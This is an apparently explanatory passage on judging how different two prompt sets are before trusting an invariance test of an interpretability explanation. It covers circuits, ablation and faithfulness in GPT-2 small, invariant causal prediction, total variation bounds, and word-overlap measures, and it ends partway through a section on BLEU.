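# Measuring how different two sets of prompts are before trusting an invariance test on a language model

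## What an invariance test shows and why the choice of environments matters

A language model is a neural network that reads a text, the prompt, and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain those predictions by the computations inside the network. Researchers usually find an explanation on one set of prompts, often a handful of sentence templates with different names filled in. To find out whether it holds elsewhere, they run an invariance test, which checks whether the explanation, or the score that supported it, stays the same on a second set of prompts. Each set of prompts from a single distribution (one template, topic, language or user group) is called an environment.

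How strongly passing an invariance test supports an explanation depends on what changed between the two environments. If none of the changes would make a wrong explanation fail, it will pass as easily as a right one.

### Activations, probes, circuits and ablation

A language model processes a prompt through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces the prediction. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect some property of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. High probe accuracy is fairly weak evidence that the model uses that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places this evidence at association, the lowest rung of a ladder that rises through intervention to counterfactuals. It shows that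 the property can be decoded from that layer, but the model may or may not use it.

A circuit is a more ambitious explanation. If the model is a graph, with components as nodes and the signals between them as edges, a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which move information from one position in the text to another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of these heads and proposed that they find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and then output the one that remains.

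Ablation is the standard way to check such a claim. The researcher overwrites some activations during a run to delete the information they carry. The replacement can be zero, random noise, an average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation), or the value from a different prompt (resampling). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that averaging and resampling delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts and leave whatever is constant across them.

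Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains after the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit running alone, $\varnothing$ the model with the circuit ablated too, and $m$ the gap between the raw scores (logits) of the right and the wrong answer. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 that it does no better than the empty baseline. Values outside that range do occur. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the baseline. The full model's average gap was 3.56 and the circuit fell short of it by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

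Part of any such score comes from the ablation rather than the circuit. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because one name always repeats in the task's own sentences and the average would have preserved that. Invariance tests can have the same problem. If the answer is the first name in every reference prompt, mean ablation leaves that information in place outside the circuit, and a circuit that cannot track word order can look complete. Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits, found by four discovery methods on four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that a common faithfulness score ranked higher reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts.

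### Why stability counts as evidence

If we knew the true causal graph by which GPT-2 small picks the name, we could compare the circuit with it. Researchers have such graphs for small models they build around a known computation, but not for ordinary trained models, which may not have a unique one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that several incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well. They propose treating a circuit as a statistical estimate and reporting how much it changes when the data change. Faithfulness does not measure this variation because it describes one circuit on one data set.

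Stability also matters for a causal reason, because a component that really produces the answer should go on doing so when irrelevant features of the prompt change. A coincidental match between a component and the answer lasts only as long as the prompts preserve it. In the sentence about Mary and John, Mary is the name that occurs once, and she is also the first person mentioned. If every prompt has this order, a circuit that merely copies the first name gives the same answers as the three-step one. "Copy the first name" is then a rival explanation, a wrong account that fits the first environment as well as the proposed one, and word order is its cue. Lin and Liu (2026) summarise the problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* as "Validation is not identification." Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, only one of them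 magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

Both passing and failing an invariance test can be hard to interpret. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in different examples with the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish variation caused by drawing a new batch of the same kind of prompts from variation caused by rephrasing. They attribute the variation from rephrasing to the model itself, because different templates tend to activate different circuits. A failed test may therefore mean that the explanation was wrong from the start, or that it was right for the first environment but the model works differently in the second. A passed test is also ambiguous, because Rai and colleagues found that one circuit can be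 faithful to two tasks that the model handles by distinct mechanisms.

### Stable scores and stable conditional distributions

Two different procedures are called invariance tests. In the more common one, the researcher measures faithfulness or probe accuracy in both environments and passes the explanation if the score stays high. Rai and colleagues, for example, take a circuit found on one prompt variant, run it on another, and compare its score with that of the circuit found on the second variant. They count a lower score as a failure only if the gap exceeds the noise, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the test prompts.

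The other procedure comes from causal statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe that intervening on any variable other than the target leaves the target's distribution, given all its direct causes, unchanged. For a language model, the target is the next word, and the proposed cause might be a probe's reading or the output of a few attention heads. The researcher groups prompts by the value of the proposed cause and checks whether the model's outputs within each group have the same distribution in both environments.

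The two procedures can disagree. Suppose an activation is thought to decide which of two names the model outputs, and in each environment it signals "first name" on half of the prompts and "second name" on the rest. In one environment, the output matches the signal 95% of the time when the signal is "first" and 85% of the time when it is "second". In the other, the two figures are swapped. Overall agreement is 90% in both, so the score test passes, but both conditional distributions have shifted by ten percentage points, so something besides the signal must be affecting the output. The score test can also fail when the relation between signal and output is unchanged. If the 95% and 85% stay fixed but only a tenth of the prompts carry the "first" signal, overall agreement drops to 86%.

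The conditional test therefore comes closer to testing a claim about causes, but a proposed cause can pass it trivially. Later layers compute the output from the activations of earlier ones, so conditioning on a complete layer gives perfect invariance in every environment. The test is informative only when the proposed cause is much smaller than a complete layer.

### A pass is a failure to reject

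Both procedures can refute an explanation. Neither can confirm one. Peters and colleagues are careful about the wording in their gene-knockout example, where one gene's activity varies more in the experimental data than in the observational data. Once they condition on the activity of a second gene, the difference is no longer significant, and they conclude that invariance "cannot be rejected". They also describe the limiting case: if all environments are identical, many different sets of supposed causes pass, because nothing has changed that could expose the wrong ones. (What environments must change to leave only the right set is a matter for the theorems on identification.)

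How strongly a pass supports an explanation depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects a wrong explanation. If a test rejects a correct explanation 5% of the time, the correct explanation passes with probability 0.95, and a wrong one passes with probability one minus the power. With a power of 0.80, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the correct explanation over the wrong one by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If the odds were even before the test, the probability of the correct explanation rises to about 83%. With a power of 0.05, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

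A test's power is always relative to a particular rival hypothesis, and a large sample does not guarantee high power. Suppose that 2% of the prompts in the second environment reverse the order of names, and that the rule "copy the first name" fails only on those. A researcher who samples 50 prompts from that environment has a 36% chance of drawing no reversed ones, so even a test that rejects the rule after a single failure has only 64% power.

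### Indirect objects in four environments

Indirect object identification shows how much the result of an invariance test depends on the choice of environments. Set A consists of prompts like the one in the first row of the table, always with the receiver named first. Set B changes only the places and objects. In set C, the other person is the giver, so the right answer changes. Set D has three people. The last three columns show what three rival rules would output.

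| Set | Example prompt | Right answer | Copy the first name | Pick a name other than the latest one | Pick the name that occurs before "store" and not after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| B | When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to | Mary | Mary | Mary | no output |
| C | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | John | Mary | John | John |
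| D | When Mary, John and Sam went to the store, John and Mary gave an apple to | Sam | Mary | John or Sam | Sam |

A pass from A to B could rule out the rule in the last column, which uses the word "store" as a landmark, but a pass from A to D could not. Set D still contains "store" and "apple", so an explanation that depends on either word can pass, even though D looks like the bigger change, with an extra person, a longer sentence and a different answer. Set B cannot rule out "copy the first name", but C and D both can. Only D can rule out the rule that avoids the latest name.

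A model's accuracy can also differ between prompt sets. Rai and colleagues report that GPT-2 small picks the right name in 98.8% of prompts with the receiver first and 99.6% with the giver first, but in only 60.8% of three-person prompts. An explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so a drop in the score on set D would be hard to interpret for this model.

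Sets A to D cannot rule out the rival explanation that the model drops every repeated name, however many prompts we take from them. In all four sets, the right answer is both the only name that occurs once and the only person who is not giving. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) separates these two properties by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", just before the clause in which John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. Dropping every repeated name would then leave no name to output, yet GPT-2 small still favours Mary about 89% of the time.

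### How far apart two environments are

The simplest exact measure of the gap between environments is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event:

$$TV(P,Q) = \max_E |P(E)-Q(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcomes in common. With two possible outcomes, it is the difference in how often either one occurs. If the second-named person gives in 90% of one environment's prompts and 60% of the other's, the distance is ½(|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3. If the model always answers correctly, the rule "copy the first name" mispredicts its answer on 10% of prompts in the first environment and 40% in the second, so the rule's error rate rises by exactly 0.3.

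No rule's error rate can change between two environments by more than the total variation distance between them. If that distance is 0.02, a rival rule that mispredicts 1% of the time in the first environment mispredicts at most 3% of the time in the second, a difference few tests would detect. Passing an invariance test is therefore weak evidence against such rivals when the distance is small.

We can conclude much less from a large distance, because the distance depends on what we compare. If we compare whole prompts, sets A and B are at distance 1, since every prompt in A mentions the store and none in B does. Sets A and C are also at distance 1. If we record only whether the first- or second-named person gives, A and C are still at distance 1, but A and B are at distance 0. Given enough prompts, a statistical test will detect a difference between almost any two environments, but measuring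 the size of that difference is a separate task. Neither result shows that the environments differ in the cue a rival explanation relies on. For example, "copy the first name" relies on word order, which does not change from A to B.

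## What invariance theory requires environments to change

We could judge sets A to D by eye because we had a list of rival rules, each with a visible cue. Researchers rarely have such a list, but causal statistics has conditions on the environments that don't require one. Most come from invariant causal prediction, the method for which Peters and colleagues devised the conditional test. The conditions concern which variables change, by how much, and whether the environments still overlap afterwards.

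### Invariant causal prediction

The method starts from a target, $Y$, and a list of measured variables that might cause it. For a language model, $Y$ might be the name that the model outputs, and the variables might be probe readings or the outputs of attention heads. Peters and colleagues assume that some set $S^*$ of these variables determines $Y$ in the same way in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

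The rule $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ stay the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The variables can have any distribution. In a causal graph without hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ (its parents) satisfy the assumption as long as no environment intervenes on $Y$.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, requires that an environment neither act on $Y$ directly nor change the mechanism that leads from the variables to $Y$. Ideally, it should also change the distribution of the variables. The two requirements always hold when the variables are a complete layer of a language model, but may not when they are a handful of attention heads. If other heads also influence $Y$, and the new prompts change the outputs of those heads, the environment affects $Y$ without going through the chosen heads,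 and even the right heads can fail the invariance test.

Prompts can be sorted into environments by any property that precedes the model's answer, such as template or topic. Peters and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds under such a split, but they exclude splits based on $Y$ or on anything that $Y$ affects. Sorting prompts by whether the model answered correctly breaks this rule, and discarding the prompts it got wrong can cause the same problem.

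The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, including the empty set, test at a chosen level (say 5%) whether the distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset kept.

Peters and colleagues give two versions of their test for linear models. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

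With a 5% test, everything the method reports is a true cause with probability at least 95%. This is because the test rejects the true set $S^*$ at most 5% of the time, and if $S^*$ survives step 2, the intersection in step 3 cannot contain anything outside it. Mistakes about other subsets can then make the answer shorter, but they cannot add a false cause.

In *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) work through an example with a yes-or-no target, which resembles a model choosing between two names. One variable, $X_1$, causes $Y$, and another, $X_2$, is an effect of $Y$. The second environment lowers $X_1$ by 1 on average and adds 0.8 to $X_2$. They fitted a model of $Y$ to each subset of these variables and checked whether its errors were related to the environment. Only the subset containing just $X_1$ passed. The two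 variables together predicted $Y$ more accurately than $X_1$ alone, so a researcher choosing by accuracy would have picked the wrong explanation.

Testing every subset is infeasible for most circuits. The attention heads of GPT-2 small have $2^{144}$ subsets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the size of the subsets or screening the variables first, but almost 500,000 subsets have at most three heads, and the circuit for indirect objects has far more than three. Interpretability researchers therefore tend to run step 1 only on the explanation they already favour, and to skip step 3.

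### Environments that do not differ

If the two environments are random halves of one set of prompts, every subset passes, apart from the 5% of false rejections that the test allows. The empty set passes too, so the intersection of the passing subsets is empty and the method reports no causes. As Bühlmann notes, the guarantee holds even when the environments involve no actual perturbation, but it does not cover power. A researcher who tests only a favoured circuit on the same two halves will see it pass, as any other subset would.

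The empty set is a simple positive control against this mistake. As an explanation, it means that none of the listed variables is needed to account for the output, and testing it only requires comparing the model's outputs in the two environments. Let $Y$ record whether the model picks the first-named or the second-named person. The right answer is the first name in both set A and set B, so the empty set passes if the model answers correctly. Passing on A and B is therefore almost no evidence for an explanation of how the model chooses between the two positions. The right answer in set C is the second name, so the empty set fails between A and C for the same model.

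Merging environments can also hide a difference between them. Suppose a cue occurs in 50% of the original prompts, 90% of the prompts from one new template and 10% of those from another. Pooling equal numbers of prompts from the two new templates gives a rate of 50%, the same as in the original prompts. Peters and colleagues describe pooling as a trade-off, because larger samples give each test more power but fewer distinct environments leave more subsets that no test can reject.

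More data from the same kind of environment is a poor substitute for an environment that differs. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports a simulation with two identical environments and a third that reversed the sign of every spurious relationship. Using all three with 25 samples each gave markedly better results than using only the two identical ones with 50 each, despite the smaller total.

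Simulations in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) suggest that more environments help if they bring more variation. The number of environments alone can mislead. In *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, Mey and Castro (2024) generated 100 environments and counted how often invariant causal prediction missed at least one of two true causes. It missed one or both in 34% of runs when the variances differed from environment to environment, and in 50% when 99 of the 100 environments were alike. For their own variant of the method, the figures were 24% and 70%. A benchmark of 100 paraphrases that all preserve the same cue is closer to the case with 99 similar environments.

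### How far a score can move between similar environments

For environments that are nearly identical, the total variation limit on error rates extends to graded scores. Let $s(x)$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a prompt $x$, such as the probability that the circuit running alone gives to the full model's answer. The difference between its averages in environments $P$ and $Q$ is

$$E_P[s]-E_Q[s]=\sum_x s(x)\,\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)$$

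Prompts that are more common in $P$ contribute positive terms. Since $s(x)$ is at most 1, those terms add up to no more than the sum of $P(x)-Q(x)$ over the same prompts, which is the total variation distance. All other prompts contribute zero or less, since $s(x)$ is never negative. The same argument with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged covers the opposite direction, so

$$\big|E_P[s]-E_Q[s]\big|\le TV(P,Q)$$

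The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) also states that some score between 0 and 1 always reaches the limit, so no tighter limit holds for every score.

When the distance between two environments is 0.04, the average score of any explanation therefore changes by at most 0.04, whether the explanation is right or wrong. If a circuit and its rival both score 0.87 in the first environment, both score between 0.83 and 0.91 in the second. A test that allows a drop of 0.05 will pass every explanation, apart from sampling error.

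Larger distances can be less informative than they look, because a rival explanation fits the first environment well by definition. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) replaces the single limit with a curve that takes the starting value into account. For bounded scores, this curve is the same as the one for the best possible test between the two distributions. For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1 have a total variation distance of 0.38. A rule that errs on 1% of cases under the first can err on at most about 9% under the second, while the single limit would allow 39%.

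Neither limit applies directly to faithfulness, because it is a ratio of two average logit gaps, and logit gaps have no fixed range. For example, if the full model's gap exceeds the baseline by 1.0 on every prompt and the circuit's exceeds it by 0.9, faithfulness is 0.90. Replacing 4% of the prompts with ones where the full model's excess is 11 and the circuit's is still 0.9 raises the full model's average excess to 1.4 and lowers faithfulness to 0.64, although the distance between the environments is only 0.04. A large drop in faithfulness between similar environments may therefore come from a few extreme prompts alone. Reporting the share of prompts on which the circuit and model agree, alongside faithfulness, adds a score to which the limit does apply.

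To use the limit, we also need a value for the distance. According to *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009), no estimator of total variation distance is consistent for all pairs of distributions, though researchers can estimate lower bounds, for example from the accuracy of a classifier that separates the two sets. A low lower bound does not prove that two environments are close. That paper lets the score run from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so our 0.04 would be 0.08 there.

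### The size and the direction of a shift

A small linear model shows how much change a test needs, and of what kind. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y=X_1+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+\varepsilon_2$$

The three noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. In a language model, $Y$ could be an activation in a middle layer. $X_1$ could be an earlier activation that causes it, and $X_2$ a later one that copies it imperfectly. The rival explanation is that $X_2$ causes $Y$.

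If we predict $Y$ from $X_2$ alone by linear regression, the slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of $X_2$. With $v$ for the variance of $X_1$, that is $(v+1)/(v+2)$, or 0.667 in the first environment. The rival fails the test if this slope changes. Raising $v$ from 1 to 1.1 moves it only to 0.677. To detect that difference with 80% power at the 5% level, by comparing slopes alone, a researcher needs about 30,000 samples from each environment. Raising $v$ to 4 moves the slope to 0.833, and about 100 samples are enough. The usual approximation gives both figures:

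$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(V_1+V_2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two slopes, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their sampling variances multiplied by $n$. $V_1$ is 0.222, and $V_2$ is 0.219 at $v=1.1$ and 0.139 at $v=4$. Almost all of the reduction in the required $n$ comes from $\delta$, which is squared and is about 15 times larger at $v=4$ than at $v=1.1$.

Collecting many slightly different environments may not compensate for a small shift. Mey and Castro analyse a test that compares the smallest and largest residual variance across environments. Suppose each environment has 20 samples, and $X_1$ has variance 1 in half of the environments and 1.1 in the rest. By their formula, the test at the 5% level still accepts the empty set at least a third of the time, however many environments there are. A test that pooled environments with the same variance would do better,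 but the researcher would have to know which ones to pool.

No change to $X_1$ can rule out a different rival hypothesis, that $X_1$ and $X_2$ jointly cause $Y$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ gives each of them a weight of 0.5. Once we know $X_1$, only the noise in $Y$ remains unknown, and how well $X_2$ reveals that noise depends only on the variances of $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The weights therefore stay at 0.5 however far $X_1$ shifts. If we instead raise the variance of $\varepsilon_2$ to 4, $X_2$ becomes a noisier copy of $Y$, so its weight falls to 0.2 and that of $X_1$ rises to 0.8.

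| Proposed causes | Quantity compared | First environment | Variance of $X_1$ raised to 4 | Variance of $\varepsilon_2$ raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of $Y$ | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| $X_1$ | Weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | Weight | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

The shifts in the last two columns each widen one normal distribution from variance 1 to variance 4 and leave every other mechanism unchanged, so both put the new environment at the same total variation distance from the first, 0.32. Only the shift in $\varepsilon_2$ exposes the pair, so a researcher could not use any measure of overall distance to choose between the two environments.

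The full method and the single check also give different results here. When only $X_1$ shifts, only $X_1$ and the pair pass, and their intersection, $X_1$, is the right answer. A researcher who tests only the pair sees it pass and accepts a wrong explanation. When only $\varepsilon_2$ shifts, the pair fails, but the empty set passes along with $X_1$, so their intersection is empty and the full method reports nothing.

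### Which variables must change

Peters and colleagues prove that several conditions are each sufficient for the method to find all the parents of $Y$ in linear models with normal noise. One is that every variable other than $Y$ has its own environment, in which the researcher either fixes that variable at a value other than its usual mean or changes the variance of its noise. A single new environment can also be enough if it disturbs the noise of all the variables at once by independent random amounts, which is probably closer to what happens when someone writes a new template. In some graphs, and for all but exceptional parameter values, one intervention on the last parent in the causal order is enough. Intervening on an effect of $Y$ only rules that effect out as a cause, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others achieves nothing.

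Fixing a variable at its mean can fail completely, as one of their counterexamples shows. Let $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y$, where $X_2$ is pure noise and $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$, so both variables are causes of $Y$. In the original data the two contributions of $X_2$ cancel, leaving $Y = \varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_Y$. Fixing $X_2$ at 0 gives the same $Y$. Fixing $X_3$ at 0 instead gives $Y = X_2 + \varepsilon_Y$, which has the same distribution if $X_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ do. The empty set then passes the invariance test, even though the experimenter has intervened on both causes and, if the noise is continuous, any two of the three environments are at total variation distance 1.

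Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, conclude that the benefit of a new environment depends critically on which variable it targets and how. They therefore propose rules for picking interventions that reveal the direct causes quickly. For prompts, this would mean choosing each new template to test the explanations that earlier templates have not ruled out, whereas a benchmark of ready-made paraphrases fixes the templates in advance.

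In the preprint *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) splits the usual requirement for "sufficiently diverse" environments into two conditions. Parent activation requires that, for every subset of the variables that omits at least one parent of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given that subset differs between at least two environments. Descendant activation requires the same for every subset that contains a descendant of $Y$, meaning a direct or indirect effect. If both conditions hold and no environment changes the mechanism of $Y$, the subsets that pass the invariance test are exactly those that contain all the parents of $Y$ and none of its descendants.

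In the linear example, raising the variance of $X_1$ provides parent activation but not descendant activation, so the pair still passes the invariance test. Raising the variance of $\varepsilon_2$ provides only descendant activation, so the empty set passes. Parent activation is usually the condition needed to rule out rivals that rely on a surface cue, because they leave out the real cause and use something correlated with it. For example, sets A and B never vary which name is repeated independently of the order of the names, so parent activation fails between them.

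Changing each parent does not guarantee parent activation. Patel adds the condition that the effects must not cancel, which Peters and colleagues' counterexample violates. A response that levels off can also violate it, because if a large shift in one cause pushes $Y$ onto the flat part of its curve, changes in the other causes no longer show up in $Y$. Next-word probabilities level off near 0 and 1. On prompts so easy that the model gives the right name a probability of 0.999, a researcher could vary a real cause considerably and see no change in the output. Patel concedes that no one can tell from the data whether the effects cancel.

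Even with ideal environments, an invariance test can't rule out some sets that include more than the parents. If a subset contains all the parents, it still passes after adding any variable that is not an effect of $Y$, because the extra variable carries no further information about $Y$. A circuit with several irrelevant heads can therefore be perfectly invariant. To find the parents, the researcher has to remove components one at a time and check that the invariance breaks. Patel proves that, under the two activation conditions, the set of parents is the only invariant set from which no variable can be removed without breaking the invariance.

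Patel checked these claims on simulated data with eight variables, three of them parents, and eight randomly generated models. With 1,000 samples per environment, the test accepted the true parents in every model and rejected every smaller subset of them. Depending on the sample size, it also accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets that added one irrelevant variable to the parents. Eight models are few, but such high acceptance rates are strong evidence against the idea that only the true causes are invariant.

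In a further experiment, Patel deliberately removed parent activation. The simulation had 1,000 variables, four of them parents of $Y$, and five environments with 2,000 samples each. Patel scored the overlap between the reported and true parents from 0 to 1. The intersection rule scored 0.41 when the four new environments all disturbed every parent, 0.15 when each parent changed in only one environment, and 0.03 when the parents never changed. It failed safely, returning almost no variables and hardly any false causes. An alternative rule, which reports the smallest subset that passes, fell only from 0.50 to 0.27 because it kept naming variables without the information needed to identify them. An interpretability researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that passes is using something closer to this alternative rule.

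### The margin and the sample size

The activation conditions require only some difference between environments, however slight. With a finite sample, the difference must also exceed the estimation error, so Patel's margin condition sets a minimum. Suppose a vector represents each environment's distribution of $Y$ given a candidate subset $S$, and let $D(S)$ be the sum of the squared distances between these vectors and their average. $D(S)$ is 0 if $S$ is invariant. The condition requires a positive margin $\gamma$ such that $D(S)\ge\gamma$ for every other candidate subset.

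Patel proves that the method then recovers the parents with high probability if

$$\gamma > 4E\,(1+\sqrt{E})^2\,\epsilon_n^2$$

where $E$ is the number of environments and $\epsilon_n$ is the largest error in estimating any of the distributions from $n$ samples. With two environments, the margin has to be about 47 times the squared error. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a smaller margin may do in practice, but the proof shows how the quantities trade off. In the best case $\epsilon_n$ shrinks with the square root of $n$, and halving the margin doubles the sample required. If the error shrinks only with the fourth root, halving the margin quadruples it. The smallest environment sets the pace, since the researcher has to estimate every distribution well. Ten thousand prompts from one template do not make up for 50 from another.

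When the number of prompts is fixed, the margin determines the smallest useful shift. The linear example already relates sample size to shift, with a limit of roughly 100 samples at $v=4$ and 30,000 at $v=1.1$. The calculation for prompts and named rivals works the same way.

In the simulation with 1,000 variables, Patel first narrowed the candidates to ten. At 500 samples per environment, the test accepted on average 25 of the 210 subsets of four variables and 0.8 of the ten single variables, though no single variable could be right because there were four parents. At 2,000 samples, those averages dropped to 4 and 0. The overlap between the smallest accepted subset and the true parents rose from 0.06 at 250 samples to 0.50 at 2,000, and the method found exactly the four parents in 38% of runs. The environments were equally diverse throughout, so the passes at smaller sample sizes came from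 low power.

The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of subsets tested. In the simulation with eight variables, almost every individual decision was right even at 500 samples, but the method accepted the parents and rejected every smaller subset in only 38% of models. That share rose to 88% at 2,000 samples. Researchers who compare dozens of candidate circuits and keep the smallest one that passes face the same risk, because a single false pass can determine which circuit they keep.

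### Common support and the upper limit on shift

The conditional test limits how different the environments can be, because it compares the outputs of prompts with the same value of the proposed cause. It therefore needs common support, meaning values that occur in both environments. If a value occurs in only one environment, the test has no second distribution to compare, so it cannot support a claim of invariance at that value.

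Suppose, for example, that the proposed cause is an activation that signals either "first name" or "second name". If it works as claimed, it always signals "first name" in set A and "second name" in set C. The two sets then have no value in common, so the conditional test is undefined, even though C was the obvious choice for using scores to expose the "copy the first name" rule. Mixing the two name orders within each environment fixes this, because each environment then contains both signals. The environments only have to overlap in the variables that the explanation uses. Sets A and B share no prompts, but they do overlap in this sense because the signal takes the same value in both.

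If two environments hardly overlap, a researcher can still fit a curve in each and compare the curves, but this requires an assumption about the relation in the gap between them. In the linear example, we could move the mean of $X_1$ from 0 to 8, leaving almost no overlap between the two distributions, and still compare the slopes if the relation is a straight line across the gap. We seldom have a good reason to assume a straight line for the activations of a language model.

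Reweighting has a similar limit. In *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) resample data from one distribution to resemble another, and warn that the weights can become very large where the first distribution has much less mass than the second. If 1% of one environment's prompts reverse the order of names and 50% of the other's do, each reversed prompt in the first must get 50 times its original weight. With 1,000 prompts from the first environment, ten would make up half of the reweighted sample.

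Invariance tests become unreliable well before the overlap disappears. Patel compared several tests on simulated data with ten variables, five environments and strong shifts, and measured how often each one rejected the true parents (a Type I error). The intended rate was 0.05. One test, which grouped samples by a regression's prediction of $Y$ and compared the environments within each group, had an error rate of 0.493. Samples with equal predictions can come from quite different regions, where the regression makes different errors, and the test treated those differences as changes in the mechanism.

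The generalised covariance measure, a standard test of conditional independence, had an error rate of 1.000, so it rejected the correct explanation every time. The test estimates how likely each environment is given the variables. After a strong shift, the variables nearly determine the environment, and small errors in that estimate dominate the result. A researcher using this test would conclude that no explanation is invariant.

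Patel's preferred test groups samples by the variables themselves and shuffles the environment labels within each group. It kept the error rate between 0.060 and 0.087 but lost power. Against the true parents plus one effect of $Y$, its power was 0.28, compared with 0.86 for the ungrouped version. At that power, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the true parents over the larger set by only about 1.3. The factor is 6 or 7 for the ungrouped version, but its error rate was 0.160 when the response levelled off.

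All of Patel's experiments use synthetic data with a known causal graph. An attempt to build a benchmark from real data failed because the tests lost their calibration. The exact error rates will not carry over to prompts and activations, where nobody knows the true set of parents. The trade-off behind those rates probably will, because it comes from comparing environments. A shift that separates right explanations from wrong ones also makes the environments more different, and beyond some point a correct explanation is as likely to fail the test as a wrong one.

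## Evidence from the words in the prompts

So far we have treated the distance between two environments as known, but in practice a researcher must estimate it from two lists of prompts. The easiest way is to compare their words. Most word measures need no language model, and anyone can check the result by reading the prompts. But most of these measures ignore how the words are arranged, and rival explanations often depend on that arrangement.

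### Vocabulary overlap

Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

Set A includes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A prompt like those in set B might replace "store" with "museum" and "an apple" with "a key". Each version has 11 distinct words. Of the 14 distinct words across both, they share eight (when, Mary, and, John, went, to, the, gave), so the overlap is 0.57. If Mary gives the apple instead, as in set C, the 11 words stay the same and the overlap with the original sentence is 1.0, although the right answer changes from Mary to John.

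Jaccard overlap therefore ranks the two changes in the wrong order for a researcher who wants to rule out "copy the first name", because only changing the giver can show whether the model follows that rule.

Jaccard overlap also ignores frequency, so a word in one prompt out of a thousand counts as much as a word in all of them. A similar measure, term vocabulary overlap, is the share of the second text's vocabulary that also occurs in the first, so it depends on which text comes first. In the three-person sentence from set D, 11 of the 12 words occur in the sentence from A, while all the words in A's sentence occur in D's. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, removed very common words before computing such measures and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. That is sensible for comparing topics but risky for prompts, where the cue may be a word like "and"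 or "the".

### N-grams and BLEU

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so counting n-grams recovers some of the word order. The best-known measure is BLEU, which researchers in machine translation use to compare a translation with a reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of n-grams in the new text that also occur in the reference, counting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The factor $b$ penalizes texts shorter than the reference and equals 1 when the lengths match.

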